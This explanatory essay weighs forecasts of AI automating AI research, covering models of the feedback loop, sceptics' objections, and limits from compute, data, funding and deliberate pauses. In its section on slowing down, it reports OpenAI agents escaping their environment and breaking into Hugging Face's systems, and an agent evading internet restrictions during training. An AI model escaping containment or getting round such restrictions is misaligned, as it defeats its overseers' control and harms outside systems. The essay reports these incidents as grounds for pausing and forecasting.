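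Early in 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which gives some idea of how much the conclusions depend on the details. It leaves out research taste and has no separate stage of coding automation. AI does a share f of research tasks and people do the rest, with f rising along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Because people can concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, research labour is multiplied by 1/(1 − f). Automating half the tasks doubles it, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

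Kwa chose conservative assumptions, and the model's median date for 99% automation was late 2032. Even so, in most runs AI software became at least 1,000 times as efficient by 2035. One can therefore expect a large effect without accepting the disputed parts of the AI Futures Model, though expecting it in 2027 does depend on them. Kwa's forecast also predates METR's findings about Anthropic. If AI multiplies researchers' labour tenfold there, as Cotra estimates, the formula implies that it already does the equivalent of 90% of the work, which would put Anthropic years ahead of Kwa's median run. Anyone who finds 90% implausible has reason to doubt the tenfold figure.

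### Objections to a date in 2027

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the November forecast. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. As one objection, Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

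If progress has doubled and extra experiments account for a factor of 1.24, everything else accounts for a factor of only 1.6. Once we also allow for hiring, AI's part could easily be 1.4 instead of 1.7. Tadepalli expects experiment compute to matter about as much as AI, which would require a larger increase in compute than in the example, or a smaller total acceleration. Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would settle this. But the objection is serious for the November methods, because a speedup of 1.4 would be much less unexpected under the August model.

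Tadepalli also doubts that AI's help is as large as the staff say. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, which few people there would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

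This question is better than asking for a speedup multiple, because people have to imagine giving something up for the benefit. But GPT-5.2 was already a capable coding model, so the answers measure only the improvement since late 2025. If GPT-5.2 made researchers 1.5 times as fast, the total speedup would be nearly twofold. That is still far below seven, and OpenAI's researchers may simply gain less than Anthropic's.

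Other sceptics accept most of the evidence but disagree about how much it should change forecasts. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier based on evidence the companies had already made public.

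The step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI is a separate problem. In the AI Futures Model, this step mostly requires more AI research, which automated researchers do quickly. Tadepalli replies that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which an automated laboratory can't produce by itself. METR studied only research at Anthropic, so its report shouldn't change the mind of anyone who holds this view.

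ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, tried to put a number on a related worry by modifying the November model. In this version, a research idea first has to work in a small experiment. Its gains then have to carry over to a large model, and the resulting improvement in the score has to reflect something of real value. AI can practise predicting what will carry over, because the large run eventually shows whether it was right. Judging whether a score reflects real value is harder to practise, since it requires noticing when a system has gamed the measure and testing it in actual use.

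When both kinds of judgement improve by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model forecasts TED-AI in June 2027, close to the AI Futures Project's own result. Lowering only the rate for judgement of real value, to half a standard deviation, delays TED-AI by 20 months, to February 2029. Researchers have barely begun to measure this rate, and the lower value is an assumption with no measurement behind it. The model's other parts are as uncertain as those of the original.

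## Chips, data, money and policy as causes of delay

Forecasts that put automated research in 2027 assume that companies keep adding chips and that nobody makes them slow down. Either assumption could be wrong even if AI systems become excellent researchers.

### When compute grows more slowly

If a company's training compute and software efficiency both quadruple every year, each contributes two doublings of effective compute a year, so half of the company's progress comes from chips. If AI then makes software progress 1.5 times as fast, software contributes three doublings. But if training compute now only doubles each year, the total is still four doublings, and overall progress is no faster than before.

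The table gives the pace of overall progress for other combinations, as a multiple of the original pace:

| Speed of software progress | Compute quadruples each year | Compute doubles each year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 0.75x | 0.5x |
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1x | 0.75x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.25x | 1x |
| 3x | 2x | 1.75x | 1.5x |

If compute stopped growing, software progress would have to double in speed to keep the overall pace the same. Doubling it would also be harder, because researchers would have no new chips for experiments.

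However, a company would keep its existing chips during a shortage, and a software-only intelligence explosion would need no others. If the returns to software research (r) are well above one, a chip shortage delays the explosion but may not prevent it. If r is below one, AI's help gives only a burst of progress on fixed hardware, and later progress depends largely on the growth of compute.

Fourfold growth in compute a year is hard to sustain for long. Chips need buildings, cooling and electricity, and a delay to any of these delays the rest. If chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year, a company that quadruples its compute annually needs about 2.9 times as much power each year. A company that uses one gigawatt today, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, will need about eight in two years and 23 in three. Utilities can take years to connect a large site, and local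 opponents can persuade officials to refuse permission. One refusal may only move the project to another town, but refusals in many places at once would slow the whole industry.

Funding has to grow too. Ho and Whitfill estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022. At that rate, a company that spends $10 billion this year would spend about $500 billion three years from now. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how companies finance such growth. They raise capital, buy computing power, turn it into revenue and repeat the process, while also spending enormous amounts on research. Revenue has kept up so far. In early 2026, the leading companies' combined revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year, faster than OpenAI's spending on compute had grown.

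A company that depends on investors to fund its next data centre needs them to stay optimistic, and they could still lose patience before the revenue arrives. Anthropic made a record-breaking stock market debut in November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), its shares fell below the offer price of $83 the following week, then recovered to nearly $99. A few volatile days don't show that money is running out.

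The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* If that continues, progress can keep accelerating only while research budgets grow faster than the cost of each unit.

### Running short of data

Language models learn first from text, most of it written by people, and then from training environments, and both could run short. Each environment is a task with a way of scoring attempts.

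Under the usual rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, a model trained with four times the compute needs twice the text. If compute grows fourfold each year, after five years a model will need 32 times as much text, and people won't have written that much more by then. A company can train on the same text repeatedly, but the model learns less each time.

Training environments become less useful as models improve. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the difference between its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same score. Suppose it makes eight attempts at each task. If it succeeds half the time, there is a 99% chance that the eight will include both successes and failures. If it succeeds 99% of the time, or only 1% of the time, the chance is under 8%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks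 that are hard for the latest model but not impossible.

AI can write some of its own training data. Two readers of Lambert's essay disagreed about how much that would help. One pointed to research in which models trained on AI-written text got worse. The other expected a nearly infinite supply of useful data from mathematics. Both could be right, because synthetic data is most useful when a program can check it. If a model solves only one hard problem in ten but a program can identify the correct solutions, the company can train the next model on those alone. Essays and research proposals have no such filter, so the first model's mistakes pass to the next.

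Unchecked data can also lose variety. Suppose one document in 1,000 describes an unusual method. A model that reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of never mentioning the method, in which case a successor trained only on those documents couldn't learn about it.

Salvaggio uses this problem to argue against recursive self-improvement, comparing a closed loop to a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If all the agents are copies of one model, they converge on similar tasks, and new information has to come from outside the loop. The best reply is that an AI laboratory isn't a closed loop, because every experiment gives a result that no model made up and that can be surprising.

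The evidence is mixed. The agents in the study Salvaggio cites kept using their approach after it had plainly failed, as we would expect from the microphone comparison. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment had a score to aim for and did far better. New information seems to help an agent much more when it comes with a measure of success.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research provides such measures often enough. In mathematics, AI went from struggling with four-digit sums in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. Patel expects similar progress in AI research because models can practise it thousands of times and check the answers. This argument is good for tasks such as speeding up a small training run, but weaker for choosing how to train the largest models, because nobody can do thousands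 of full-sized training runs for practice.

### Lambert and the limits of more agents

Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI, but expects so much loss along the way that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect. Lambert is less concerned about data than about the complexity of a modern language model, in which a change that improves one ability can damage several others. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without such damage. Agents are good at improving a single metric, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together.

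While Lambert was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, there was a lot of excitement about AutoML, a field that was supposed to find better model designs automatically, but it never changed how Lambert worked. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top AI researchers any time soon.

Lambert also doubts that people can use very many agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, and some can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects that AI managers assigning the tasks would soon have the same difficulty. Naam (2026) is similarly sceptical of large teams in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. Trammell's proposed experiments with teams of increasing size would test this directly.

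The evidence since Lambert's March 2026 essay is mixed. Steady exponential growth in effective compute appears as a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so "linear" progress on that scale is still very fast. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which is more acceleration than Lambert's essay suggests, but no one has yet shown that the acceleration is compounding.

The essay also treats the allocation of money and chips as a permanent limit, because people will not give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for experiments. Lambert considers this a minor source of friction. It may be even smaller than it seemed in March, since OpenAI took only six months to greatly increase the share of its research compute that runs coding models, though people still made that decision.

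### Naam's estimate of the loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that, on current data, the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a smaller shortfall, with the loop a little over half as strong as necessary. But if labour has a weight of only one third, their loop would need to be about 5 times stronger, which is the low end of Naam's range.

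These figures are all below the threshold, but they imply very different amounts of help from AI. In a simple version of the loop, an improvement from an outside source, such as a new data centre, leads to a second improvement, which leads to a third, and so on. If each improvement is g times the size of the one before, the total is 1/(1 − g) times the original when g is below one, and has no limit when g is one or more. Feedback adds 11% to 25% to the original improvement if g is 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam's estimate suggests, and more than doubles it if g is 0.55.

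Smith summarises the reasons for Naam's view: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, better models bring diminishing gains in research speed, and faster progress takes exponentially more money and compute. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress was accelerating. METR's November report on Anthropic is the best evidence against that claim. Garicano and Imas also found an acceleration, although they think ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and doubt that an intelligence explosion is likely.

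METR's report weakens the rest of Naam's argument less, because the pace can double without a self-sustaining loop. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data.

The history of computing is another reason to doubt a runaway process. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and each generation of machines has done more of the work. The industry improved enormously, but its progress never became a runaway process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), because AI companies have used models for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data.

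The history of computing shows that feedback alone isn't enough for an explosion. But people remained part of the process throughout, so their share of the work limited the overall speedup, however good the computers were (Amdahl's law). That limit disappears when machines do all the work. This history is therefore better evidence about partial automation, which is where AI research is now, than about what would follow full automation.

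### Change in the wider economy

An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not necessarily cause a singularity in the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case that economic change will be slow. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes new methods, the products built with them, early adoption, and the longer period in which people and organisations adapt. For example, a language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product. Some early adopters use the editor to create simple apps, and much later software might become extremely personalised.

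Narayanan says that models and products are far apart, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the argument, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the transformation will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains the slow pace with their "ladder of generality". Each step up the ladder requires changes by people and institutions, and buying more chips can't speed up those changes.

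Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients. If AI makes the design ten times as fast, the total falls from ten years to 7.3. Even instant design would leave seven years of testing. AI might shorten some trials by predicting which drugs will fail, but patients still have to take a drug long enough for its effects to show. Building factories and changing laws also take time.

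AI companies can avoid many of these delays because they can use their own models to write research code without first selling them, training a client's staff or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger against a sudden economic transformation than against a software-only explosion.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that many of these bottlenecks are structural and that people too often assume internal use will get around them. *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that nobody can develop general AI in isolation from the real world. If a model can learn to run a hospital only by working in hospitals, a lab can't speed up that learning much by improving its algorithms. The model could still become extremely good at AI research in the meantime.

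A year or so of evidence can't test a prediction about decades. Effects that spread through individuals may arrive sooner than those that depend on organisations. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that AI companions took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that their account of how people and AI will divide work doesn't apply to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Someone who expects superintelligence therefore has reason to doubt that account, though physical processes such as the setting of concrete would delay even a superintelligence.

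Slow adoption might not make the outcome much less dramatic. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its development of new models after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

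In a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause followed another containment failure, in which an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

Governments have caused delays too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A delayed release costs a company revenue, but it slows AI research much less if the company's own researchers can still use the model.

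In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and notes that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories said competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

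In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower progress without a halt to training. Amodei said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In November Amodei proposed a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable model to improve future models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

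A fixed wait slows a short cycle proportionally more than a long one. If a model takes 12 months to help produce its successor, a 60-day wait makes the cycle about a sixth longer. If the cycle takes one month, the same wait makes it three times as long. A wait in every cycle would also impose a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. That would rule out infinite growth by a particular date, but growth could still be faster than exponential.

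The wait is less effective than this suggests because research continues during it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because researchers kept working with the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two", but if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. Companies might also weaken the rule by making many improvements, each too small for the new model to count as much more capable.

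In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day version hopelessly inadequate. Even if there were six more generations of models before AI escaped control, and progress stopped during each wait, it would gain only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally instead. Amodei considers stopping neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

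These decisions don't show how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, and the company then stops work for three months of the year. In the other nine months it makes 18 months of progress at the old rate, so over the whole year it appears to have sped up by only 1.5 times, even though AI helps its researchers as much as before. To measure the loop, we would have to leave out the pause and allow for any ideas that researchers saved up during it.

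Better AI might ease a shortage of chips by earning the money to buy more of them or by helping to design better ones. The shortage would then be a bottleneck within a larger economic feedback loop. A pause, by contrast, is a decision to stop using that loop, and companies may pause for reasons unrelated to how strong the feedback is, as OpenAI did when its agents broke containment. If a long pause meant that no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027, that would not show that Lambert and Naam had been right about the feedback. Nor would it show that the AI Futures Project had been wrong, because its forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.
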